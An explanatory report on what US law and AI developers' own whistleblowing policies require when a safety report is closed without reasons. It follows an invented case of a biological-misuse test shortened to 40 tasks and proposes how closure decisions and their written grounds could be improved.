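The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these confidentially and anonymously, but the Act does not require the committee to reply to the employees. The requirement also does not cover a report that a biological test was shortened, because that is not an accounting matter.

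Anthropic's move to list its shares in 2026 therefore does little to help a researcher who wants to know why a report was closed. A listing brings the procedures for accounting complaints, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees from retaliation if they report suspected fraud, including to a supervisor. A safety concern could qualify for that protection if the company had misled investors about its testing. Even then, the employee would have a claim over a firing or demotion, but not over a closure notice that gave no reasons.

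Sarbanes-Oxley led to one federal duty to explain the closure of an internal report, but it benefits only lawyers. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a lawyer who represents a company before the commission and sees evidence of a serious legal violation must report it inside the company, usually to the chief legal officer. If the chief legal officer investigates and finds no violation, they must tell the lawyer the basis for that conclusion. An engineer who reported the same facts would have no such right. The rule weakens any claim that companies cannot explain closures without endangering legal privilege or confidentiality, although a company can more easily trust its own lawyers with secrets.

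The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies for retaliation, including double back pay, but not to people who report only inside the company. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower includes only people who have reported to the SEC, so Somers could not sue under the act. He had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, which an employee must normally file with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation.

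This makes it risky to wait for an internal answer. While the company investigates, an employee who has told nobody else has no Dodd-Frank protection and may not know whether the inquiry is still going on. The SEC reduces a different disadvantage of reporting internally first. If someone goes to the commission within 120 days of an internal report, it uses the date of the internal report when deciding on a financial award. For a report made on 14 September 2026, that period ends on 12 January 2027.

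Federal employees are told much more when they complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, about prohibited personnel practices such as retaliation for whistleblowing. Section 1214 of title 5 of the US Code requires the office to acknowledge the complaint within 15 days, report on its status within another 90 days, and update the employee at least every 60 days after that. Before ending an investigation, the office must normally show the employee its proposed findings and legal conclusions and allow time for comments. Its closing statement must include the reasons for stopping, the facts for and against the allegation, and a response to the employee's comments.

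Unlike an AI developer, the Office of Special Counsel is an outside investigator and has no product secrets to protect. These complaints are also about how an agency treated an employee, not whether a model is dangerous. Still, the office handles thousands of complaints a year under this rule, so an organisation with far fewer reports could also give written reasons.

### Bills in Congress and new state laws

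The main proposal in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, concerns retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

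The U.S. Congress' *S. 1792* (2025) would cover contractors as well as current and former employees, and would protect what they tell regulators, law enforcement, the federal Attorney General or any member of Congress. It would also protect a warning to their own boss, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *S. 1792*. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that workers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that *A Right to Warn* had objected to ordinary whistleblower law being limited to lawbreaking.

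The bill would not require a developer to answer a report, but it could give developers a practical reason to explain why they closed one. According to Legal 500, the bill's definition of an "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. A researcher who had warned of such a danger and received an unexplained closure might reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the bill would protect them if they reported this to a regulator.

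A second federal effort could undo California's rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would establish whistleblower protections and override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They later split it into separate bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, contains safety rules for the most advanced models. Its main requirements, as listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), are model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and do not include replying to employees.

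Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office confirmed the proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The final wording would determine whether the monthly update survives. A developer could argue that section 1107.1 is part of a frontier safety law, while California could argue that it regulates employment rather than how companies build models. In September, Obernolte hoped for a House floor vote on a combined bill in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies, but no settled plan for legislation.

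New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives reporters no protection and no right to feedback. Legislators removed the original bill's whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no section on internal reports and rules out private lawsuits over violations of the Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies the missing protections as a difference from SB 53 and gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk, but it does not require employers to give them feedback.

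Illinois has copied California's monthly update requirement almost word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to tell the reporter the status of the investigation and the actions taken, and does not mention reasons.

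A small difference in drafting may make the Illinois duty easier to enforce. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* contains both the duty to update reporters and civil penalties for a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" required under the Act. The penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Attorney General could argue that a monthly update is such a document, but the developer could answer that the Act does not require updates to be in writing. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the Act creates no private right of action, so an employee who received no updates would have to persuade the Attorney General to bring a case.

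### Where a reporter can go after an unexplained closure

A California employee who receives no reasons can take the concern outside the company immediately, because neither SB 53 nor the state's general whistleblower law requires employees to report internally first. The general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees, but only when they report a suspected legal violation. SB 53 adds protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if it breaks no law.

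| Recipient | Protection for a covered employee | Protection for other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Catastrophic danger or a legal violation | Legal violation only |
| California Attorney General | Catastrophic danger or a legal violation | Legal violation only |
| SEC | Catastrophic danger or a legal violation under state law; securities violations under Dodd-Frank | Legal violation under state law; securities violations under Dodd-Frank |
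| Member of Congress | Uncertain under SB 53; fraud on investors if the company is subject to Sarbanes-Oxley | Fraud on investors if the company is subject to Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Congressional inquiry | As for a member, plus a legal violation under section 1102.5 | As for a member, plus a legal violation under section 1102.5 |
| Press or public | No explicit protection in SB 53 | No explicit protection in SB 53 |

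The Attorney General is the natural choice for a broken framework, with the power to sue a large developer over it. Employees can use a telephone hotline that the office already runs for whistleblowers. It is less clear what the office could do about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 does not require it to tell the reporter what it decided, so a person who left the company's process for want of an explanation may not get one from the state either. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees, but without identifying details. (The Attorney General may also pass a report to other authorities, including the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.)

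Reporting to the SEC is useful only if the concern involves investors. A developer does not break securities law just by running 40 tasks. If it told investors that it always completes the tests in its framework, that statement may be false, and the SEC would have to consider whether it mattered to them. Dodd-Frank protects employees once they report to the SEC in writing, provided they reasonably believe that a securities violation occurred. This includes employees of private companies, which can also mislead the people who buy their shares.

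Reporting to Congress is riskier for a covered employee than it looks. SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" without defining the term, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes individual members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects information given to a public body that is conducting an investigation or hearing. An employee would therefore be safer waiting for a committee to open an inquiry than writing to a sympathetic senator, at least until Congress passes its own whistleblower law.

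Whistleblowers have the least protection when they go to the press. The institute found no explicit protection for public disclosure in SB 53, even when danger is imminent, whereas European law allows it under certain conditions.

### The 40-task report in San Francisco

Suppose the researcher in the invented example works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. Their job is to test for biological misuse, so they are a covered employee. They filed the report through the anonymous channel on 14 September 2026, and the first monthly update was due by about 14 October. The notice of 9 October, "reviewed with appropriate stakeholders; no further action", arrived in time.

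The notice gives the report's status, if "no further action" means that the matter is closed. Its account of the developer's actions is weaker, because SB 53 requires the developer to describe anything it did before closing the report. The researcher could reply through the channel, cite section 1107.1(e) and ask what the reviewers examined and whether anyone ran more tasks, but could not insist on knowing why the reviewers were satisfied. If the developer reports by calendar quarter, its directors should see the complaint and the response by the end of December.

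The researcher could also report directly to the Attorney General. Their best argument is that the developer broke its own framework, since a test with too few tasks does not by itself show a specific danger of mass casualties. That argument depends largely on which document contains the 200-task rule, because some developers have more than one safety document and SB 53 obliges a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act. If the rule is only in an internal manual, the researcher may have no legal violation to report and would have to rely on the danger itself.

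The developer may also have an innocent explanation that it has to publish anyway. If it has permanently reduced the test to 40 tasks and the change is material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The researcher could then go to the company's website for the reasons that the closure notice left out.

Now suppose that the reporter maintains the developer's payment system and happened to see the 40-task run in a shared log. This engineer is not a covered employee because they are not responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so SB 53 does not require the developer to let them use the anonymous channel or to send them updates. If the company's own policy allows them to report, the company can close the report with a one-word reply, or no reply, without violating the section.

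Section 1102.5 still protects the engineer from retaliation if they reasonably believe that the developer violated its published framework, and they can take that claim to the Attorney General. Their position is much weaker if the framework never promised 200 tasks. A covered researcher who believed that the model posed a catastrophic danger could report it and be protected even if the developer had followed every rule. An explanation of the closure therefore matters more to the engineer, who may have no other way to find out whether there was a violation to report, but California law does not require the developer to give one.

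## What AI developers' own policies promise

In the United States, an employee whose safety report has been closed usually has to rely on the company's own policy for an explanation, because the law requires so little. Published policies are fairly precise about how to file a report but much vaguer about what happens when it is closed. OpenAI commits to telling people who raise an AI safety concern that its review has concluded, but not to explaining the outcome. In its safety framework, Anthropic commits to documenting its findings and briefing its board, but not to replying to the person who made the report.

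### Reading a policy for its closure terms

A typical whistleblowing policy mostly covers who may report, what they may report and the ban on retaliation. To understand how a report ends, an employee needs to know who decides to close it, what the company will tell the reporter and by when, what reasons it will give, and whether anyone else can review the decision. These answers may be scattered. For example, OpenAI puts one promise about communicating outcomes in its section on how to raise concerns and the others several paragraphs later.

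Small differences in wording change how much a policy promises. "We will" is a commitment, "we aim to" is a target, and "as appropriate" leaves the choice to whoever handles the report. It also matters which procedure a promise belongs to, since a deadline for harassment complaints does not help a researcher who reports that a test was shortened. Employees can't count on a company to do more than it has written down, although it may.

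The table compares OpenAI's policy of January 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An investigator, who then seeks a manager's agreement on the outcome | The compliance team with subject experts, who may escalate the matter | The Responsible Scaling Officer addresses reports; staff can choose another recipient |
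| What the reporter learns | That the company has resolved the issue, and the outcome | That the review has concluded | No promise |
| By when | Acknowledgement within 2 business days (a target); update within 30 days | No deadline | Prompt investigation, but no deadline for a reply |
| Reasons | No explicit promise | No explicit promise | Findings documented, with no promise to share them |
| Internal review | None described | None described | None described |

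### OpenAI's two tracks

In the misconduct track, OpenAI promises to follow up about the outcome "as transparently as we can" while protecting privacy and legal obligations. This makes openness the default, and the company needs a privacy or legal reason to withhold something. Suppose an employee reports that a colleague falsified a test result. OpenAI could refuse to disclose the colleague's punishment, but it would struggle to explain why privacy prevented it from saying that investigators had compared the result with the logs. However, the promise is only to follow up about the outcome, so OpenAI could reply "we found no violation" and maintain that it had kept its promise.

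The investigator in this track is more independent at the start of a case than at the end. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing function can begin and conduct investigations without management's approval, even when they involve senior managers (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). But a manager has to agree on the outcome, and a reporter who is told only the outcome can't tell whether the manager changed it.

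OpenAI's two-day target, 30-day update and promise of a transparent outcome are part of its misconduct procedure and don't cover AI safety concerns. For those, OpenAI promises only to tell the reporter that the review has concluded, and the compliance team decides whether to share anything more. The promise directly follows a sentence about anonymous reports, so read strictly, it could cover only anonymous reporters, though OpenAI presumably means to tell named reporters too.

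OpenAI explains in the policy why it handles the two kinds of report differently. It wants the safety review to give staff another way to help improve the company's decisions, so it does not treat the review as a formal investigation. It considers safety questions hard to judge without a lot of context, and would rather staff raised them first in ordinary research and launch discussions. It also warns that some people who report concerns will not be completely satisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

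This is a reasonable case for a lighter procedure. Somebody can lose their job over a misconduct inquiry, so it needs interviews and a formal finding, whereas a dispute over the size of a test mainly needs an expert and the results. But a lighter procedure does not by itself justify telling the reporter less. A dispute over test design often has no accused person whose privacy needs protecting. And when a decision rests on judgement, the reporter can learn very little about that judgement from the outcome alone, since "no further action" could follow from a careful argument or a careless one.

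The time it takes to write reasons is a better defence for not giving them, and for some reports it is a fair one. If staff could demand written reasons every time they lost an argument, the compliance team might spend its days summarising meetings that the reporter had attended. But OpenAI defines the purpose of the review as finding out who made the decision and what information they had, so the team has to establish those two facts anyway and could pass them on in a couple of sentences.

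Secrecy is a weaker objection to explaining a closure to someone inside the company than to someone outside it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revised policy, it pointed out that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. A researcher who received an explanation containing sensitive details would therefore normally have to keep them confidential.

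### How the choice of track changes the closure notice

A report that the company broke its safety framework, even unintentionally, could belong in either track. OpenAI defines misconduct to include any violation of law related to the safe development or testing of AI, and a large developer may be breaking the law if it departs from the framework it publishes under SB 53.

If the developer in the 40-task example had adopted OpenAI's policy, then in the misconduct track it would have aimed to acknowledge the report of 14 September by 16 September and would have had to send an update by 14 October. The one-line notice of 9 October would have met the deadline for an update. But it would hardly have been as transparent as possible, because the developer could have given the number of tasks in the test without revealing anyone's private information. In the safety track, the same notice would have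 fulfilled the only specific promise the policy makes.

The researcher would therefore be wise to identify the legal requirement in the report and include any evidence that someone deliberately shortened the test. The company still chooses the track, and the policy describes no way to challenge that choice.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026, and what it left out

OpenAI's current policy is better than the one it replaced. In the policy's first published version, OpenAI (2024) told staff that they "may be provided with feedback on the results", case by case, and only if they had given their name and contact details. In 2025, the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging reports, sending updates or resolving cases.

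The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy already separated alleged misconduct from "concerns about business or policy decisions", which the company referred to the teams responsible for the subject. A researcher's objection to a launch could therefore be sent to the people who had planned it. In 2026, OpenAI made its compliance team responsible for tracking safety concerns and involving experts, and allowed the team to raise those concerns with senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

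European employees will not learn from OpenAI's policy that they may have a legal right to reasons. Its appendix for the European Union covers who has protection, where to report and how to ask for a meeting, but has no clause on feedback. The Irish supplement lists types of wrongdoing and outside authorities, but does not mention that Irish law requires written reasons after some closures. Employees keep their rights despite these omissions, but someone in Dublin who checks only the company's document could accept a one-line notice as all that the company owes.

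OpenAI's January policy was still current in October 2026, when Diario TI consulted it for *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026), an article about the firing of three OpenAI staff members. Koch (2026) cited the firings as evidence against self-regulation in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI maintained that they had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

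### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with help from whistleblowing scholars and lawyers, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI reported preliminary findings that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI replied that it had started revising the policy before it received the assessment, so the count doesn't show how much the recommendations influenced the changes.

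AIWI counts the deadlines for acknowledgements and updates among the improvements, but its assessment does not mention that these deadlines are part of the misconduct procedure. The score therefore overstates the improvement for a researcher with a safety concern.

For a reporter whose case is closed without explanation, the most important gap in OpenAI's policy is the lack of an appeal. AIWI found no direct route, even to the board's safety committee, for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. It also found no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires and no sign that OpenAI measures how well its system works. AIWI acknowledges that the company may do some of these things in practice. An appeal would be of limited help if OpenAI still gave no reasons, because the reporter would not know which finding to contest.

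The assessment is part of a campaign called Publish Your Policies. At the campaign's launch in July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) named OpenAI as the only frontier developer to have published its whistleblowing policy. The campaign asks companies to publish their investigation and feedback timelines, their appeal procedures, and a clear statement of which promises employees can enforce. As a further step, AIWI wants figures on results, such as how many reports the company resolved, how satisfied the reporters were and how often they appealed. Its ratings cover only how much a company publishes, so a company with a poor system could score well by describing it fully.

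### Anthropic's promises to investigate and document

Anthropic has published a detailed procedure for handling reports that it may have broken its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company had already committed, in the May 2025 version of the policy, to letting staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, of possible noncompliance.

Anthropic published the procedure in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports went through software from the hotline company NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's behaviour. Research partners who test the company's models also seemed able to use the channel. Anthropic promised to check compliance through monitoring, internal reviews and external reviews, which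 AIWI considered a first among frontier developers.

Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the revision adds reporting channels, lets employees inquire informally about possible violations, and aligns the procedure with the framework it had rewritten that month. Neither this description nor AIWI's summary of the December version mentions telling whistleblowers the outcome of their reports or the reasons for it.

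The informal inquiry could still help. A researcher who noticed that a team had run 40 tasks could ask whether the framework permitted this before accusing anyone of a breach. A useful answer would have to explain what the framework requires, which may be most of what the researcher wants to know. Employees who go straight to a formal report might get less explanation than those who ask a question.

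The framework has stronger rules about investigating reports than about responding to the people who make them. Anthropic commits to promptly investigate every report, correct any substantiated problem, and document the report and the findings. It updates the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it did not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board and may tell the public. It does not similarly commit to notifying the person who raised the concern.

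Anthropic could easily fill this gap by telling whistleblowers why it closed their reports. It has promised to write down its findings in every case and to brief the board about the reports, so it could base a closure notice on that work after removing some names and security details. Many other companies could object that an explanation would mean extra work because nobody has written the reasons down.

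A less obvious problem is that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, makes judgement calls about what the framework means, and also receives and addresses reports of noncompliance. If the officer had approved the 40-task test, a report about it could reach the person who approved it. Anthropic offers some protection by giving staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer. For reports about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the researcher may not know who approved the test, and may not realise that the report concerns the officer.

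If the developer explained in a notice that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved 40 tasks and later reviewed the complaint, the researcher would see this conflict and have a good reason to ask someone else to look at the complaint.

### The rest of Anthropic's reporting system

The published procedure does not cover everything an Anthropic employee might report. AIWI noted in December 2025 that other policies, not yet public, covered legal violations and misconduct unrelated to the framework. Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that it had a non-public whistleblowing policy and expected to share more soon.

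Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, briefly summarizes the company's whistleblowing arrangements but does not reproduce a full policy (Anthropic, 2026). It lists three channels: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the company's commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises confidentiality, but the summary does not describe how a report is closed in any of the three channels.

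An employee also has to work out which of Anthropic's frameworks contains the rule. The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The noncompliance procedure applies to the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rule requiring 200 tasks were only in the Frontier Compliance Framework, the promises to document findings and brief the board would not clearly apply to a report that the company had broken it, even though breaking it could have more serious legal consequences.

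Employees may find some of the reasoning in the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These cover the dangers of its models and whether it considers those dangers justified. Anthropic shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. The reports must discuss noteworthy changes in how the company reduces risk. A researcher might therefore learn months later why the company thought its testing adequate, but not what anyone concluded about the concern they had reported.

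### Whether anyone publishes figures on closed reports

Anthropic's rules for the Risk Report do not require the company to disclose how many noncompliance reports it received or how it closed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a detailed account of the report published on 14 August, mentions no figures or individual cases from the reporting channel.

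Anthropic did publish much more embarrassing facts. It disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. It also had an instance of its model Claude review the draft report, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the result. Readers learned from this review that staff, including senior people on both sides, had argued over whether to raise the company's estimate of one risk. If a company can tell the public that its experts disagreed about a risk rating, it can probably tell one of its own researchers why their concern did not prevail.

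There are few other sources of figures. AIWI reports that Anthropic once informally shared some information on the use of its channel, in a review of its framework with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The current framework requires an outside review of the company's procedural compliance about once a year, but does not commit Anthropic to publishing it. The reviewer could check whether the company had documented its findings and updated the board, but the framework makes no promises to reporters for the reviewer to check.

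When AIWI wrote its open call in 2025, none of the major AI developers published measures of how well their reporting systems worked. Publishing such measures is more common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Such figures could show whether a company closes nearly every safety report without action, though a reporter would not learn from them why a particular case ended.

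### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind may have made the strongest promise of any developer, but outsiders cannot check it. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to choose among six descriptions of their deadlines for handling reports. One company, apparently Google DeepMind, chose the most generous, under which the company acknowledges a report within seven days, gives updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, and lets the reporter go to its leadership or to outside parties such as regulators if it misses a deadline. Such a promise would matter a good deal to a researcher in London, where the law gives no general right to feedback.

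The company pointed the institute to Google's public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Outsiders can't tell whether "final outcome" includes an explanation without seeing those policies. In its survey, the institute did not ask whether companies give reasons for closing a report or let whistleblowers appeal. Its closest question was about retaliation claims, for which Google DeepMind and Anthropic both reported having an investigation procedure with appeal rights. An employee may therefore be able to challenge a finding about how the company treated them, but not one about the danger they reported.

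These survey answers also deserve some caution. When the institute asked whether OpenAI protects disclosures to outsiders, including regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the broadest option, but its accompanying note refers only to government agencies. In the Dutch study that AIWI cites, Google ranked among the bottom three companies for the quality of its whistleblowing system. That fits poorly with the answer on deadlines, although the study concerned Google as a whole and not its AI laboratory.

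xAI promises less and publishes less. It told the institute that it had no specific timelines and that its policy covered violations of laws and regulations. It did not select breaches of its safety framework, or safety concerns that break no rule. If the policy works as described, compliance staff could close the 40-task report as out of scope unless the researcher could identify a law that the company had broken. The company's explanation for keeping the policy private, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded in July of that year, was that it applied only to xAI employees. This is true of most staff policies, including some that companies publish.

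Even less is publicly known about Meta and Microsoft. Meta had not published its whistleblowing policy when AIWI reviewed the field in January 2026, and it is not among the companies whose survey answers the institute released in November 2025. Microsoft appears in neither those answers nor AIWI's ratings. Employees of both companies can check the internal policies for the terms on closure before filing a report.

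### Whether employees can enforce these promises

An American employee would find it hard to sue over a closure notice that fell short of the company's policy. In AIWI's view, internal policies create enforceable rights only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason, and their contracts usually preserve management's discretion. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that made its commitments against retaliation binding beyond what the law already requires, or that warned staff these commitments might be voluntary.

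Courts in California sometimes treat an employer's written policies as part of an implied contract. But an employee who sued because the company closed a report without giving reasons would have to show that it had promised to give them, and neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's framework clearly promises this. Even with a clear promise, the employee might recover little, because it is hard to put a monetary value on not receiving an explanation. Someone who lost their job after relying on a promise would have a more substantial claim.

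Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. It publishes each version with a record of the changes, so an employee can find out which rules were in force on a given day. An employee who reports under an unpublished internal policy would be sensible to keep a copy of the version in force at the time, if company rules allow it.

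Who can enforce a promise depends partly on which document contains it. California's Attorney General can enforce the framework that a large developer publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic's commitments to investigate reports and document the findings are in its voluntary framework. It is unclear whether the Attorney General could enforce those commitments unless Anthropic's SB 53 framework repeated them.

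Developers have opposed at least some attempts to replace voluntary promises with legal duties. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That concern has some force when an employee wants to take documents to an outsider, but much less when the company is writing to its own employee, who already has a duty of confidentiality.

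A promise that nobody can enforce directly may still matter in another dispute. Suppose Google DeepMind's internal policy guarantees a final outcome within 90 days, and a researcher in London hears nothing for six months and then goes to the press. The researcher could point out to a British tribunal that the company missed its own deadline.

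## Reaching a decision and recording its grounds

A developer cannot give a reporter better reasons than it has. If the compliance team closed the 40-task report after a five-minute talk with the head of testing, even a carefully written closure notice could describe only that talk. A good explanation therefore depends on who makes the decision, which questions they ask before closure, how much evidence they require and whether they listen to the reporter.

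ISO's whistleblowing guideline makes concluding a case a separate step. This helps because an inquiry can otherwise end when the investigator has nothing left to check, without anyone deciding what the evidence meant. But ISO wrote the guideline for organisations of every kind, and it gives recommendations, not requirements. The closest models for disputes among technical experts are procedures that American government agencies created for their own staff.

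### Choosing the decision-maker and the question

The person who decides whether to close a report should not have made the decision it criticises, or work for somebody who did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rules on this for its Differing Professional Opinions program, which handles safety disagreements among its staff. Under the program's directive (NRC, 2023), the immediate and second-line supervisors of the employee who raised the disagreement cannot chair the review panel, and nobody with authority over that employee should sit on it. As far as possible, the panel also excludes people who helped to form the disputed position.

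An AI developer would find it hard to follow these rules strictly. It may have few people who understand biological-misuse tests, and most of them may have worked on the test in dispute. They can still explain the test to someone else who makes the decision, or the company can bring in an outside expert.

The decision-maker and the reporter should then agree on what the report alleges. An NRC panel sends the employee a short summary of the issues for comment, and may go ahead if the employee doesn't reply within ten business days. This helps keep the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. For example, if a researcher reports that a test was too small, finding that the team ran it competently doesn't address the report. The NRC also tells panels to disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives.

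### Separating fact, rule and judgement

The 40-task report contains a question of fact, a question about a rule and a question of judgement. In the version below, the developer's framework requires 200 tasks unless its safety committee approves fewer in writing, and extra safeguards apply to any model that can solve half the tasks.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: did the team run only 40 tasks? | Logs from every system the team used | Yes. No other run exists |
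| Rule: did the framework allow this? | The framework in force that day, and any written approvals | No. The head of testing approved the smaller test, but the committee never saw it |
| Judgement: was the remaining risk acceptable? | The score, its margin of error, the safeguards and expert opinion | Yes. The model solved 4 of the 40 tasks |

The researcher was right that the team cut the test and that the framework did not allow it, but the model was still safe enough to release. The developer could reasonably keep the model available. It should still fix its approval procedure, and in California it may have broken the law by departing from its published framework. The researcher would learn none of this from a notice that reads only "no further action".

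A different score could reverse the judgement without changing either of the other findings. If the 40 tasks are roughly a random sample, a score of 4 out of 40 suggests that the model could solve between about 3% and 24% of all such tasks, which is well short of half. A score of 18 out of 40 gives a range of about 29% to 62%, so nobody could tell whether the model could solve more than half. If the team picked the 40 quickest tasks, neither range is a good estimate for all such tasks. The decision-maker therefore has to establish how the team chose the tasks before asking an expert whether the risk was acceptable.

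Separating the questions also shows how much to defer to an expert on each one. The head of testing deserves a good deal of deference on whether a score of 10% is reassuring, much less on what the framework means, and none on how many tasks are in the logs.

NASA's procedure for dissent includes a similar separation, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six federal agencies by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The people who disagree write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, then each side's position and reasons. The manager who receives it can see where the disagreement begins.

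### Deciding how much evidence is enough

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be before treating an allegation as true. Civil courts usually ask whether the allegation is more likely true than not, a test called the balance of probabilities or the preponderance of the evidence. Some American civil cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

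"More likely than not" is a sensible default for findings of fact inside a company, though a developer may want stronger evidence before it fires somebody. It is a poor test for deciding whether to take a precaution. Suppose a precaution imposes a burden *c* and would prevent a loss *h* if the concern is right, which has probability *p*. On average, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. If the loss would be 100 times the burden, a probability just above 1% is enough. Running another 160 tasks might take a few days, while missing a dangerous capability could be disastrous, so the developer should be willing to run them on quite weak evidence.

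If the logs are missing, the decision-maker should record that. Writing only "not substantiated" would make the researcher sound mistaken, when the developer failed to keep records that only it could keep.

When the question is whether a risk is acceptable, the decision-maker has to state how much risk the company tolerates and why it believes this model is within that limit, because no standard of proof can settle the question.

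### Hearing the reporter and writing the findings

Before the findings become final, the reporter should see the main facts and have a chance to correct them, much as the Office of Special Counsel must normally allow federal employees to do. The reporter may know about a run that the investigator missed. Anonymous reporters can comment through a two-way portal. In an older method, used by the NRC, a manager who knows the employee's identity passes messages between the employee and the panel.

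The written findings should answer each question separately and identify the evidence for each answer. The NRC requires enough detail for an independent reader to understand the basis for the conclusions. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), on a dispute about the packaging and shipping of radioactive waste, rules on the employee's objections one by one. For example, the panel found one objection substantiated because it could not understand why NRC staff had accepted the plant operator's review of how far the problem extended. Findings on the 40-task report would be much shorter, probably a page.

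### What written grounds add to a decision

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so a person who gives one makes a commitment about other cases. Suppose the developer writes that 40 tasks were enough because the model scored far below the level that requires extra safeguards. It should then accept 40 tasks for other models with equally low scores, unless it can point to a relevant difference, and it cannot use the same reason for a model that scores just below that level. If the decision-maker is reluctant to apply the reason to the next model, the reason probably needs revising. Writing only "No further action" creates no such commitment, so nobody has cause to check whether the reasoning holds for other cases.

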